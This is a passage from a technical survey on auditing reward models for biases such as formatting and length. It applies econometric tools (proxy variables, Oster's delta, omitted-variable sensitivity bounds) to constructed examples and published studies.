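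Another reward model's score is a more promising W, because both models may respond to the same unnamed driver. But the other model probably responds to formatting too. Suppose its score is U + aM plus noise. The two-proxy calculation then gives −0.3 − a, the difference between the two models' responses to formatting, instead of the audited model's response, −0.3. If the other model penalises formatting equally, a is −0.3 and the estimate is zero.

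Other models' scores may also share errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models ranked the outputs of the language model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models did. Two reward models with the same base would share this preference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that using models from different providers doesn't guarantee independent failures. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), reading the models' hidden activations instead of their answers did not reduce the correlation of errors across models, which was 0.28 for activations and 0.25 for answers.

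These studies mostly concern wrong answers, not errors in measuring a driver, but shared measurement errors would clearly bias the estimate. Suppose Z and W both equal U plus noise with a variance of 1, and half of that variance is common to both. The two-proxy method removes only the noise they don't share, so the estimate is −0.04 instead of −0.3. If they share all the noise, the estimate is 0.066, as with a single proxy.

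Facts outside the text, such as who wrote it or what instructions the writer received, could make a better Z because they can affect the score only through the text. They don't fully satisfy condition 2, since a better writer may also be correct more often, and U would then have to include correctness. But they don't have the direct effects on the score that rule out length and exclamation marks.

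### Two features of the same text

Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data*, studied whether two proxies can come from one text. They consider a medical condition, such as irregular heart rhythm, that may influence both a patient's treatment and recovery but is missing from the structured records. Language models can guess from clinical notes whether the patient has it. If both proxies are guesses from the same note, anything else in that note can influence both, which violates the independence condition. They propose using two notes written for different purposes, such as a nurse's note and a heart scan report.

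In a fully simulated test with a true effect of 1.3, proxies from separate texts gave errors of 0.004 and 0.043, depending on whether one or two models made the guesses. Proxies from the same text gave errors of 0.130 and 0.107.

Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith also propose a check that doesn't require the missing variable. It measures how much a "yes" from one proxy multiplies the odds of a "yes" from the other. A value near 1 suggests that at least one proxy is uninformative, while a very high value suggests that they share more than the missing variable. Both same-text designs failed the check at an upper limit of 2, which the researchers chose. Two different models reading the same text produced a value of about 8.

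They then used real hospital notes and diagnoses with simulated treatments and outcomes. Using one language model for both notes gave more biased estimates than using two, perhaps because the model made similar guesses whatever the note contained. Using separate notes didn't always work either. In one case that failed, some patients had lung cancer, which influenced both the radiology and the nursing notes.

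Two features of one response can in principle be independent given the driver. For example, if the writer's care were the only thing the sentences of a response had in common, a measurement from the first half and one from the second would be independent given care. In real responses, both halves also share a topic, a writer and a level of difficulty, so each of these would have to be in the vocabulary of named concepts or have its own proxies.

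An auditor could use two other texts by the same writer as proxies, but these reflect the writer's usual care. If the reward depends on the care in this particular response, the two texts are related to each other, and possibly to the response's formatting, in ways that U does not explain. This design therefore suits a driver that stays the same across a writer's texts, such as a language model's style.

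A valid W is easier to find for a concept that the auditor can remove cleanly. For example, another model could score the response with its Markdown removed, and formatting would have no direct effect on that score. But an auditor who can produce that version can also give it to the audited model and compare the two rewards without using proxies. The two-proxy method would be most useful for concepts that nobody can cleanly remove, such as thoroughness, and valid proxies are hardest to find for those.

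### When length is a consequence of the concept

Many auditors control for length without checking what made the response longer. Suppose a worked example raises the reward by 0.2 at equal length, but also adds 100 words, which raise it by another 0.3. A regression that controls for length gives the worked example a weight of 0.2, but adding one raises the reward by 0.5 in total. The 0.2 is the right figure only for judging whether the model rewards worked examples for anything besides their length.

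*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) makes this kind of adjustment when it ranks chatbots against a baseline. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the chatbot and the difference in length, then sets the length difference to zero. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, so the method seems to work well for ranking chatbots. The higher correlation doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot began to explain its answers more fully.

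Reducing a reward model's sensitivity to length can also remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work from 2025 that tested two ways to do this. Both reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

Controlling for length can even create a bias where none existed. Suppose formatting and U are uncorrelated, so the short regression gives formatting its correct weight of −0.3. Both formatting and U make responses longer, although length itself has no effect on the reward:

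length = M + U + noise

If the noise has a variance of 1, adding length to the regression changes the weight on formatting from −0.3 to −0.8. Among responses of equal length, those with more formatting tend to have less U, because formatting accounts for more of their length. The auditor introduced this correlation by controlling for length.

### When the controls already contain the concept

Even a harmless control can fail if it is too closely tied to the concept. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests reward models for several social biases and checks whether length explains the results. In one test the texts differ only in a pronoun, which changes the length by a constant, so no regression can separate the pronoun's effect from the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises a similar concern about AlpacaEval, whose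 result for equal length is an extrapolation if a chatbot never gives answers as short as the baseline's, which AlpacaEval doesn't check.

Griliches described a milder version of the problem. Suppose the true weight on schooling is 0.1, and 10% of the variance in recorded schooling is error. Controlling for ability, which predicts 25% of the variance in recorded schooling, gives an estimated weight of 0.087. Adding family background, so that the controls predict half the variance, lowers the estimate to 0.080. If the controls predicted 90%, the remaining variance would all be error and the estimate would be zero. Concept scores from an imperfect judge can have the same problem.

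An auditor can control for a text embedding to try to account for everything else in a response, including drivers nobody has listed. But the embedding also contains the concept. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows that controlling for it can therefore destroy overlap, meaning that similar texts no longer occur both with and without the concept. If a classifier can predict the concept from the embedding with an error rate of 1%, then at most 10% of texts have a predicted probability of containing the concept between 0.1 and 0.9. The other texts have almost no counterparts to compare them with.

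Their remedy is to hide the words that define the concept before computing the representation. They tested this on simulated documents in which the true effect was 0.5 and a simple comparison overstated it by 0.110. They represented each document by its mix of topics and estimated the effect in several ways, including ordinary regression and weighting by the predicted probabilities:

| Representation | Texts with a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Bias with regression | Bias with weighting |
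|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 99.98% | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Defining words deleted | 1.7% | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| All linear traces of the concept erased | almost none | 0.110 | 0.110 |

Erasing every linear trace of the concept solved the overlap problem but brought back all the original bias, because erasing everything that predicts the concept also erases the part of a confounder that causes the bias. This is why MCCE fails to correct weights. Deleting only the words that define the concept leaves the confounder in place.

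Neubrander and colleagues repeated the test with about 13,500 real Amazon reviews and simulated outcomes. The concept was whether a review's sentiment words were positive or negative, and a small language model produced the representation. For yes-or-no outcomes, hiding the sentiment words reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.029 under weak confounding and from 0.235 to 0.100 under strong confounding. An established method that kept those words visible had biases of 0.17 to 0.21. With that method, only about 2% of reviews had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with at least 96% when the words were hidden.

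They also analysed 8,000 real complaints to a US financial regulator. Complaints with more hedging were 3.3 percentage points less likely to receive a timely response. With the hedging words hidden during training, the estimated effect was −0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to 2.3. Nobody knows the true effect, so the comparison doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

For an auditor, hiding the concept should work best when a short list of symbols or words defines it, as with Markdown headings, which are easy to delete. Thoroughness is harder to remove because it is spread across the whole response. Even for headings, the remaining text must be a good indicator of U. In the constructed example, a representation of the text without formatting is another proxy for U, and its reliability would have to exceed 0.61 for the estimate to have the right sign.

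Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, propose a different solution for texts that a language model generates for an experiment. They produced 607,500 texts by strengthening chosen SAE features inside three language models while the models responded to council meeting comments, political advertisements and Reddit posts. For each feature, they compared the 20% of texts in which it was strongest with the 20% in which it was weakest.

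Strengthening a feature may also change other parts of a text, so the researchers wanted to control for the text's embedding. The full embeddings predicted almost perfectly which group a text belonged to, so the researchers predicted each number in the embedding from the group and kept only the part the group did not predict. When outcomes were simulated with a true average effect of 5, controlling for these residualised embeddings gave much smaller errors than controlling for the full ones.

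This seems to contradict the result of erasing all traces of the concept only because Feldman and colleagues generated the simulated outcomes from the residualised embeddings. Nothing that residualising had removed could therefore confound the effect. With a real confounder, residualised controls would leave the bias in place, as MCCE's pseudo-concepts do.

Their mathematical result allows for this failure, because it only limits the error to at most 2Lδ. Here δ is the largest difference that remains between the two groups in the rest of the text after controlling, and L is the most that the outcome can change per unit of that difference. Suppose strengthening a feature also raises U by 1 on average, and each unit of U adds 1 to the reward. Residualising U removes this average difference from the control but not from the texts, so δ is still 1. The estimated effect is then wrong by 1, which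 is within the bound of 2.

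## Judging the missing part by how estimates move when concepts are added

An auditor who has no good proxy for a missing driver can still look at how the estimates changed when they added the concepts they could measure. Even if the weight on formatting barely moved after they added length, politeness and tone, it could still move a lot if they added something else.

Economists often check for omitted variables this way. Oster (2013), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, reviewed the non-experimental papers that three leading economics journals published in 2012 and found that 75% checked how their results changed with different controls. Oster points out that the check is informative only if the missing variables relate to the variable of interest in much the same way as the measured ones do. Few papers state this assumption, and fewer test it.

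### The selection ratio

Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005) turned the habit into a calculation in *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*. They asked whether Catholic high schools in the United States help their students or just attract students who would have done well anywhere. Among students who had attended a Catholic school in eighth grade, those who went on to a Catholic high school were 8 percentage points more likely to graduate and 15 points more likely to attend a four-year college.

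They then calculated that, to account for the whole graduation gap, unmeasured differences between students would have to be 3.55 times as strongly related to school choice as the measured ones, which they thought highly unlikely. For the college gap, the figure was 1.43 times. If measured and unmeasured differences were equally related to school choice, the effect on graduation would fall to about 5 points and the effect on college to 2 or 3.

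Oster calls this ratio δ (delta). For a reward model, divide the reward into a part that comes from formatting, a part that comes from the other measured concepts, and a part that comes from everything missing. Then

δ = (slope of formatting on the missing part) / (slope of formatting on the measured part)

where each slope is the average rise in formatting when that part of the reward rises by one point. The definition requires the missing part to be uncorrelated with the measured concepts, so Oster first removes from it whatever those concepts can predict.

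Oster's main addition was to take R² into account. A control that explains almost none of the outcome can hardly move a weight, so a stable weight means little if R² was stable too. Call the regression that includes the measured controls but not the missing driver the medium regression. If δ is 1, and a further technical condition holds, the weight in the long regression is

medium weight + (medium weight − short weight) × (maximum R² − medium R²) / (medium R² − short R²)

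The maximum R² is the R² the regression would reach if it included the missing variables. The formula measures how far the weight moved for each point of R² gained, and assumes the weight would keep moving at that rate until R² reached its maximum.

### A maximum that economists have to guess

Wages and exam results depend partly on luck and measurement error, so no list of variables would explain them fully. Nobody knows how much a complete list would explain, so Oster looked for a reasonable maximum R² using randomised experiments, where adding controls should make little difference to the estimates. Setting the maximum to 1 would have rejected 30% of the experimental results. Masten and Poirier (2026) found in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* that most papers now set the maximum either to 1 or to 1.3 times the medium R², a rule of thumb from the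 later version of Oster's paper.

The result can depend heavily on the guess for the maximum R². *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) applies the method to a trend in human votes about language models. Adding controls lowered the estimated trend from 1.71 to 1.57 percentage points a month and raised R² from 0.001 to 0.020. Reducing the trend to zero would require a δ of 35.9 if the maximum R² is 0.026, but only 2.7 if it is 0.1.

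A reward model seems to solve this problem. Because it is a fixed function, the maximum R² is 1.

In the constructed example, the short regression gives formatting M a weight of +0.3, and controlling for the noisy proxy P lowers it to 0.066. R² rises from 0.123 to 0.465. The formula gives

0.066 + (0.066 − 0.300) × (1 − 0.465) / (0.465 − 0.123) = −0.300

This is exactly the correct weight, from a single proxy whose reliability the auditor doesn't need to know.

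The formula works because P is the unnamed driver U plus unrelated noise. Omitting U biases the weight by 0.6 and leaves a reward variance of 0.64 unexplained. Adding P removes 39% of both the bias and the unexplained variance. The auditor can't observe the percentage of bias removed, but can calculate the percentage of variance removed because the maximum R² is known. Since the two percentages are equal, the auditor can work out how much bias remains. They would also be equal for a better or worse proxy, so the formula would still give −0.3. δ is 1 because formatting rises by 0.6 per point of the measured part of the reward and by the same amount per point of the missing part.

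### A second driver that causes no bias

Now suppose the reward has another unnamed driver V:

r = −0.3M + 1.0U + 1.0V

V has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to M, U and P. For example, it might be correctness, in a collection where correct and incorrect answers are equally well formatted and equally careful. Omitting V doesn't bias the weight on formatting, but it changes the result of the formula:

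| | U only | U and V |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on formatting alone | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Weight after adding P | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| R² with formatting alone | 0.123 | 0.052 |
| R² after adding P | 0.465 | 0.196 |
| Weight from the formula, with a maximum R² of 1 | −0.30 | −1.24 |
| Correct weight | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The formula treats all the unexplained variance as if it came from drivers like U. Most of it now comes from V, and adding V would not change the weight, so the formula adjusts the weight much too far. δ has fallen to a third, but an auditor who has measured neither driver can't know that.

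The formula would give −0.3 again if the auditor set the maximum R² to 0.42, the share of variance that M and U explain together. Oster recommends excluding unrelated variation from the maximum in this way. In wage data, much of that variation is measurement error, and an economist may have some idea of its size. A reward model has no such error, but it can have any number of drivers unrelated to formatting. The auditor knows that all the drivers together explain 100% of the variance in reward, but to use the formula, they need the share explained by the drivers related to formatting.

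Basu (2021), in *Bounding Sets for Treatment Effects with Proportional Selection*, objected that there is no reliable way to choose the maximum R², and this objection applies to reward models too. The rule of thumb of using 1.3 times the medium R² doesn't help much here. It gives −0.03 both with and without V, which has the right sign but is a tenth of the correct size.

### Reversing a sign can be easier than reaching zero

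Most researchers who report δ give the value that would make the weight exactly zero, and treat anything above 1 as reassuring. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of how generative search treats Reddit comments, reports values of 2.7 for formality, 3.4 for comment length and 13.7 for links. These values seem to imply that missing variables would need to be at least that strong to reverse the direction of the association.

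Masten and Poirier prove that this conclusion is wrong. They distinguish the smallest δ that would make a weight zero from the smallest that would reverse its sign. The second can be much smaller than the first. Unless the researcher adds further assumptions, it is never above 1, so the method cannot show that a sign is robust by the usual standard.

This is possible because the weights consistent with a given δ and maximum R² are the solutions of a cubic equation, which can have three. As δ changes, a new solution can appear on the other side of zero without any existing solution crossing zero.

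The problem is worst near δ = 1. If a missing driver and the measured concepts together predict the amount of formatting almost perfectly, the long regression has very little independent variation in formatting. It can then fit the same scores with a huge positive or a huge negative weight on formatting, because the missing driver can cancel either one. Masten and Poirier show that δ is close to 1 in all such cases.

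The first version of the constructed example, without V, has this problem too. At δ = 1, the only weight consistent with the data and the method's assumptions is −0.3. At δ = 0.99, there are two, −0.295 and about +130. The second is implausible, because it means that one standard deviation of formatting adds about 130 points to a reward whose own standard deviation is 0.85, but the method does not exclude it.

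Other reversals are more plausible. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) found that more people joined the Nazi Party in German towns with more clubs and associations. Masten and Poirier recalculated δ for this result with a maximum R² of 1. Making the weight on clubs and associations exactly zero requires a δ of −32, so the result looks extremely robust. But making the weight negative requires a δ of only 0.586, and the negative weight is of the same order of magnitude as the original.

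The simple formula does not show this instability. It raises the estimate for the German towns from 0.17 to 0.53. Without the extra technical condition, δ = 1 allows two values, −0.09 and 1.89. Changing δ slightly adds a third possible value, which is −18.7 at δ = 0.99 and 15.6 at δ = 1.01.

Masten and Poirier suggest limiting the size of the bias to exclude the extreme solutions. They tested this on two collections of published regressions, covering 58 applications in economics. Among recent results that passed the usual test, with the maximum R² set by the rule of thumb, the median δ needed to bring the estimate to zero was 2.46. The median δ needed to reverse its sign was 1.21, even when they assumed the bias was at most ten times the original estimate. At the 90th percentile, the two values were 13.22 and 1.66.

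They also calculated how tight the limit would have to be for the reported δ to apply to sign changes too. In more than half of the regressions, the researcher would have to assume the sign in advance, which defeats the purpose of the test.

### What δ compares

Even a correctly calculated δ is easy to misread. Masten and Poirier describe an argument by Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) that δ is a ratio of two ratios. The numerator is the strength of the missing variable's relation to the concept divided by that of the measured variable. The denominator is the same ratio for the outcome. If a missing driver is ten times as strongly related as a measured one to both formatting and the reward, δ = 10/10 = 1. If it is a tenth as strongly related to both, δ is also 1. "Equal selection" (δ = 1) is therefore consistent with a missing driver that is much stronger or much weaker than the measured one.

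Another problem arises when the measured concepts are correlated with the missing driver. Oster removes the part of the missing driver that can be predicted from the measured concepts, which satisfies the mathematical requirement but changes what δ measures. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025) show that δ can then lead to wrong conclusions about robustness, and that it need not be close to 1 even when measured and missing variables are equally important.

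For example, suppose politeness is named and playfulness is not. Both raise the reward by the same amount. Polite answers contain more formatting and playful ones contain less, to the same degree, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.5. Although the two drivers are equally strong, δ is −3. It would be −1 if the traits were uncorrelated. An auditor who assumed that δ must lie between −1 and 1 would exclude the true value.

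The later paper *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026) replaces δ with a simpler ratio that allows any such correlation. When the concept is predicted from the measured and missing variables together, the ratio is the standard deviation of the missing variables' contribution divided by that of the measured variables' contribution. If an auditor assumes an upper limit for this ratio, a formula gives the lowest and highest possible weights. The ratio needed to bring a weight to zero is then the same as the ratio needed to reverse its sign.

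In the constructed example, the medium weight of +0.066 keeps its sign only if the ratio is below 0.20. If the auditor allows a ratio of 0.5, the weight could be anywhere from −0.13 to +0.26. At 0.91 or above, the weight could be any number. The true ratio is infinite, because P is unrelated to formatting once U is held fixed. The auditor would at least learn that the positive sign is fragile.

To help choose a limit, Diegert and colleagues recommend calculating how strongly each measured variable relates to the concept compared with all the other measured variables. They stress that there is "no logical guarantee" that the missing variable is weaker than any of these.

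The method of Diegert and colleagues can change published conclusions. Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse (2020) used Oster's method to argue that missing variables did not explain why American counties with a longer frontier history are more individualistic today. When Diegert and colleagues allowed the controls to be correlated with the missing variables, the results for voting and property taxes mostly held up, but those based on questionnaires were sometimes quite sensitive to this change.

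### Named concepts are not a random sample

All these comparisons use measured variables as a guide to missing ones. Altonji and colleagues give conditions under which δ would be 1. The measured variables must be a random selection from everything that affects the outcome, there must be many variables of both kinds, and no single variable may dominate. The measured and missing variables must also satisfy a technical condition on how they are related.

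They defend random selection as a rough description of large social surveys. Such surveys serve many researchers and funders, and limits on money and respondents' time keep out many relevant questions. The omissions therefore have little to do with any one research question.

People include headings, length and politeness in a concept vocabulary because these have names and are easy to score, and they leave out drivers that are hard to describe. If drivers that are easy to name relate to formatting differently from those that aren't, the named concepts will be a poor guide to the unnamed ones.

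The formula could correct too much or too little. Headings, lists and bold text tend to occur together because they are all ways of laying out an answer. A vocabulary full of them would overlap with the concept under study more than the missing drivers do, so the formula would correct too much. Correcting too little is more dangerous. In the example with two drivers, suppose the auditor has measured V, a named concept unrelated to formatting, but has no proxy for U, an unnamed driver strongly related to it. The correct weight on formatting is −0.3. Adding V to the regression raises R² from 0.05 to 0.63 but leaves the estimated weight at exactly +0.3. By the usual standard this is ideal evidence of robustness, and the formula would not change the weight for any maximum R².

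Automatic methods for finding concepts don't select them at random either. The features that Movva and colleagues extracted can reflect only what their embeddings capture, so they probably miss a particular kind of information, perhaps whether a response is correct for its prompt.

The condition that no variable dominates is also doubtful. If one concept matters far more than the rest, as length did among the style features in Chatbot Arena, the formula's extrapolation could depend heavily on whether that concept was measured.

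Auditors don't have to take random selection literally. Altonji and colleagues don't, and they expect missing variables to matter less than measured ones, partly because researchers deliberately measure the confounders that worry them most. An auditor who has already controlled for length and correctness has probably accounted for some of the worst ones. On this view, the true δ lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Reporting only the ordinary regression weight amounts to assuming δ = 0, which is hardly more plausible than δ = 1.

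Oster tested this range on a dataset constructed from survey data on education and wages, in which the true effect was known. Oster hid different combinations of the family background variables and calculated δ for each. It was between 0 and 1 in 83% of cases. Oster suggests that the method might do better in practice, because researchers usually measure the most important controls first.

The reply is reasonable for an auditor who chose the vocabulary to isolate the effect of formatting. It is weaker for a general list compiled to describe responses, since nobody chose those concepts for their overlap with formatting. It also does not answer Masten and Poirier, because a δ between 0 and 1 can still reverse a sign.

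An auditor could make the selection random by drawing controls from the features of an SAE. In Zhang and colleagues' reward model, however, controlling for all the features would give formatting a weight of zero, just as controlling for the final internal state does. The formula's target would therefore be zero, regardless of how adding a heading affects the reward.

It is more useful to repeat Oster's test on the reward model itself. The auditor hides some of the named concepts, applies the formula to the others, and checks whether it predicts the weight that the full vocabulary gives. Hiding one concept at a time makes the test too easy, because a remaining concept can often stand in for the hidden one, as bold text does for headings. It is better to hide a whole family, such as everything about tone, and predict its influence from layout and length alone. Success would show only that some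 nameable concepts resemble others, but if the formula fails even for named families, there is little reason to trust it for unnamed drivers.

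## Bounding the error by the assumed strength of what is missing

An auditor can also assume how strong the missing drivers are and calculate the largest error they could cause in a concept's weight. Economists and political scientists call this a sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) argue in *Making sense of sensitivity* that it is used too rarely. They counted 64 papers from 2017 in three leading political science journals that clearly described a way of identifying a cause without a randomised experiment, and found that only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

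### The bound

The omitted variable formula multiplies the effect of the driver by its slope on the concept. Both numbers are hard to guess for a driver that has no name and therefore no unit. Cinelli and Hazlett replace them with two percentages. Each is a partial R², which is the share of the variation still unexplained that an added variable accounts for:

largest bias = √(R²_reward × R²_concept / (1 − R²_concept)) × S

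R²_reward is the share of the remaining variation in reward that the missing driver explains, among responses that match on the named concepts. R²_concept is the share of the remaining variation in the concept that the missing driver explains. The formula gives the exact size of the bias for a single missing driver in a linear regression, and an upper limit for several drivers together. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett add in their software guide, *sensemakr*, that the limit also covers drivers with curved effects and named concepts whose effects the regression wrongly assumes are linear.

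Chernozhukov and colleagues extend the formula to flexible models and to many kinds of effect. Their version is

size of bias = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y is the square root of R²_reward, so it can't exceed 1. C_D is the square root of R²_concept / (1 − R²_concept), which has no upper limit. Leaving out a driver causes errors in predicting both the reward and the concept, and ρ measures how strongly those errors are correlated. In the earlier example where both very cold and very warm answers use heavy formatting, tone predicts both formatting and reward perfectly, but ρ is zero and so is the bias.

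S, the only factor we can estimate from the data, is the standard deviation of the reward's residual divided by the standard deviation of the part of the concept that the other named concepts can't predict. The bound on the bias therefore shrinks as the vocabulary explains more of the reward, and grows as the other named concepts explain more of the concept. The other factors depend on sensitivity parameters, which are assumptions about the missing driver. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that when the residuals follow normal distributions with constant spread, the data are compatible with any combination of these parameters, so tightening the bound requires further assumptions.

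In the constructed example, the standard deviation is 0.8 for the reward's residual and 1 for formatting, so S is 0.8. The unnamed driver U explains all of the remaining variation in the reward and 36% of the variation in formatting. The bias is therefore 1 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is the gap between the short weight of +0.3 and the correct weight of −0.3.

The auditor doesn't know those two percentages, but can calculate the possible weights for a range of them:

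| Share of formatting that the missing drivers explain | Possible weight if they explain 25% of the remaining reward | Possible weight if they explain all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.26 to +0.34 | +0.22 to +0.38 |
| 5% | +0.21 to +0.39 | +0.12 to +0.48 |
| 20% | +0.10 to +0.50 | −0.10 to +0.70 |
| 36% | 0 to +0.60 | −0.30 to +0.90 |

### Two breakdown points

A breakdown point is the smallest strength a missing variable would need to overturn a conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend reporting two of them with every regression.

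The first is the robustness value, which assumes that the missing driver explains the same share of the reward as of the concept. In the constructed example it is 31%, so drivers that explain less than 31% of the remaining variation in both reward and formatting cannot bring formatting's weight to zero. A stricter version that also allows for sampling error would be about 16% with 100 responses and 31% with a million, so the two versions are practically the same for an auditor who can score a large sample.

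The second breakdown point assumes that the missing drivers explain all of the remaining variation in the reward. A driver that accounts for 12.3% of the variation in formatting is then enough to reduce formatting's weight to zero. This figure equals the R² of the short regression because formatting is the only concept in the vocabulary. With more concepts, it would be the partial R² of formatting with the reward.

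The second assumption is true for a reward model, because the missing text properties together explain everything that the vocabulary doesn't. The robustness value of 31% rests on the assumption that they explain at most 31% of the remaining reward, which an auditor knows to be false. Cinelli and Hazlett write about data on people, for which the second assumption is very pessimistic, and they call it an extreme scenario. Treating it as the normal case for a reward model is an inference from their formulas, not a published result. Doing so makes the auditor's position a good deal worse, because a correlation of only 0.35 with formatting corresponds to 12.3%.

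The properties that explain most of the reward may have little to do with formatting, in which case ρ in the general formula is below 1. The earlier example with a second driver V, which is unrelated to formatting, is such a case. U and V together explain all of the remaining reward and 36% of formatting, and S rises to 1.28. Setting ρ to 1 gives an error bound of 0.96, but the actual error is still 0.6 because ρ is really 0.62. The possible weights run from −0.66 to +1.26. This range is too wide to be useful, but it contains the correct weight, whereas Oster's formula gave −1.24 for the same data.

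A breakdown point also doesn't measure how accurate an estimate is. Adding the noisy proxy P to the regression moved the weight on formatting from 0.30 to 0.066, closer to its true value, but the second breakdown point fell from 12.3% to 0.9% because the new weight is closer to zero.

### Where an economist gets the strengths from

Chernozhukov and colleagues use 401(k) plans to show how the bound works when the missing variable is well understood. These are retirement savings plans that some American employers offer. People eligible for a plan have, on average, $19,559 more in net financial assets than people who aren't. After adjusting for income, age, education and several other variables, the difference falls to about $9,000.

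Employers that offer a plan often add money of their own, up to 5% of salary, and the data don't show which employers do. The researchers assumed that the missing employer characteristics explain as much variation in assets as the largest such contribution would over three years, or about 4% of the remaining variation. They also assumed that these characteristics explain about 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. Under these assumptions, the bias would be at most $4,196, and the effect would stay positive even after allowing for sampling error. The robustness value was 5.4%, above both assumed strengths.

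They could choose 4% because they knew what was missing and roughly how much money it involved. An auditor has no such information about a driver that nobody has identified, and must use 100% for all such drivers together. In the retirement example, that would multiply the largest bias by five, to about $21,000, which is too large for the result to hold.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also looked for a less pessimistic value of ρ by treating each measured variable as if it were the missing one. None gave a value above one half. An auditor could do the same with named concepts, but this assumes that unnamed drivers resemble named concepts, which is doubtful for the same reasons as in Oster's method.

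### What counts as the rest of the text

We can assume the worst about the reward because C_Y is at most 1. Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, point out that C_D has no upper limit. Their example, modelled on a problem at the travel company Booking.com, is about whether customers who add something like a taxi to a hotel booking go on to book more stays. Loyal customers may do both. But two equally loyal customers on similar trips can make different choices about the taxi, so loyalty doesn't determine the choice and C_D stays finite.

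Formatting is different, because it is part of the text. If "the rest" means the whole text, it determines the formatting completely, so R²_concept is 100%, and both C_D and the bound are infinite. The infinite bound is correct, because no two responses have the same text and different formatting. Overlap therefore fails, and we couldn't learn from any collection of responses what formatting adds when everything else in the text stays the same.

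The bound becomes very wide well before that point. For a concept that is either present or absent, Chernozhukov and colleagues calculate C_D from the average of 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a response contains the concept. Suppose half of all responses have headings and the vocabulary doesn't help predict which ones. If the rest of the text predicts whether each response has headings with 90% confidence, C_D is 1.3. At 99% confidence it is 4.9, and at 99.9% it is 15.8.

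An auditor therefore has to say what counts as the rest. One choice is the text with the heading markers deleted. The weight then measures how marking a line as a heading affects the reward. But a line that reads only "Ingredients" would remain, and it would still be recognizable as a former heading. Another choice is the set of claims the response makes, regardless of layout. Dividing the answer into sections would then count as formatting. The two choices define different effects, so auditors who choose differently could report opposite signs and both be correct.

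The rest also must not include anything through which formatting affects the score, such as the model's final internal state. Otherwise S would be zero, and the error bound would be zero even though the estimated weight, also zero, would be meaningless.

Unlike economists, auditors can read the rest of a text even when they can't name what matters in it. They can train a model to predict formatting from the text with its formatting markers removed. If the model predicts 40% of the variation in formatting on new responses, some property of the remaining text has an R²_concept of at least 40%, well above the 12.3% needed to cancel the weight. The auditor would then need a further assumption about ρ to defend the sign using the bound. A low figure would be weaker evidence, since a better model might predict more.

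### Fidelity and overlap

Lin and colleagues apply the bound directly to language. They want to estimate the isolated effect of a concept, but nobody can control for everything else in a text. They therefore replace the rest of the text with a shorter representation, such as a list of word categories or an embedding, and treat the information this representation loses as the omitted variable.

The effect estimate combines two models. The first predicts the outcome from the concept and the representation. The second predicts how likely the concept is to be present, and texts where its presence or absence was unlikely get more weight. For example, if a text has headings but its other features suggest only a 1% chance of them, it gets a weight of 100. The combined estimate is correct on average if either model is correct.

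Two measures describe the quality of a representation, and smaller values are better for both. Fidelity, σ², is the average squared error of the predicted outcome. Overlap, ν², is the average squared weight. The largest bias is σν × C_Y × C_D, so σν replaces S. A richer representation usually predicts the outcome better, which lowers σ², but it also predicts the concept better, which produces extreme weights and raises ν².

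This trade-off is hard to avoid. Lin and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume overlap because any representation of the rest of the text is incomplete, but that incompleteness also causes omitted variable bias. The trade-off is sharper with a reward model than with human readers because the model's scores contain no noise. A sufficiently detailed representation could bring σ² close to zero while ν² grows without limit.

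Lin and colleagues also report a "robustness value", but they define it as the size of the estimate divided by σν. This is the value that C_Y × C_D would have to reach to cancel the weight, so it isn't a percentage and can exceed 1. In the constructed example it is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, while the robustness value by Cinelli and Hazlett's definition is 31% for the same regression.

The first experiment used Amazon reviews with artificial "helpful" votes. Each word category added as a control improved fidelity but generally worsened overlap. When the votes were a simple weighted sum of the categories, the gain in fidelity outweighed the loss of overlap, and the robustness value rose.

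In a harder version, the votes depended nonlinearly on the categories. For "netspeak" (internet slang), the robustness value stayed about the same up to six control categories and then dropped sharply. The estimate began to move away from the true effect at the same point, although its confidence interval still contained it. Adding the ninth and last category made overlap much worse, because the categories together could now predict almost perfectly which reviews contained slang. An auditor who kept adding concepts to be thorough could run into the same problem.

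The second experiment used about 5,000 Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide, to estimate which drug made a loss of more than 5% of body weight more likely. Lin and colleagues tried representing the posts as word lists, four kinds of embedding, compressed embeddings, and health facts extracted by GPT-3.5, and compared the resulting estimates with a clinical trial's result. Nearly all the estimates favored the same drug as the trial. However, every confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero, so the experiment can't show convincingly which representation is best.

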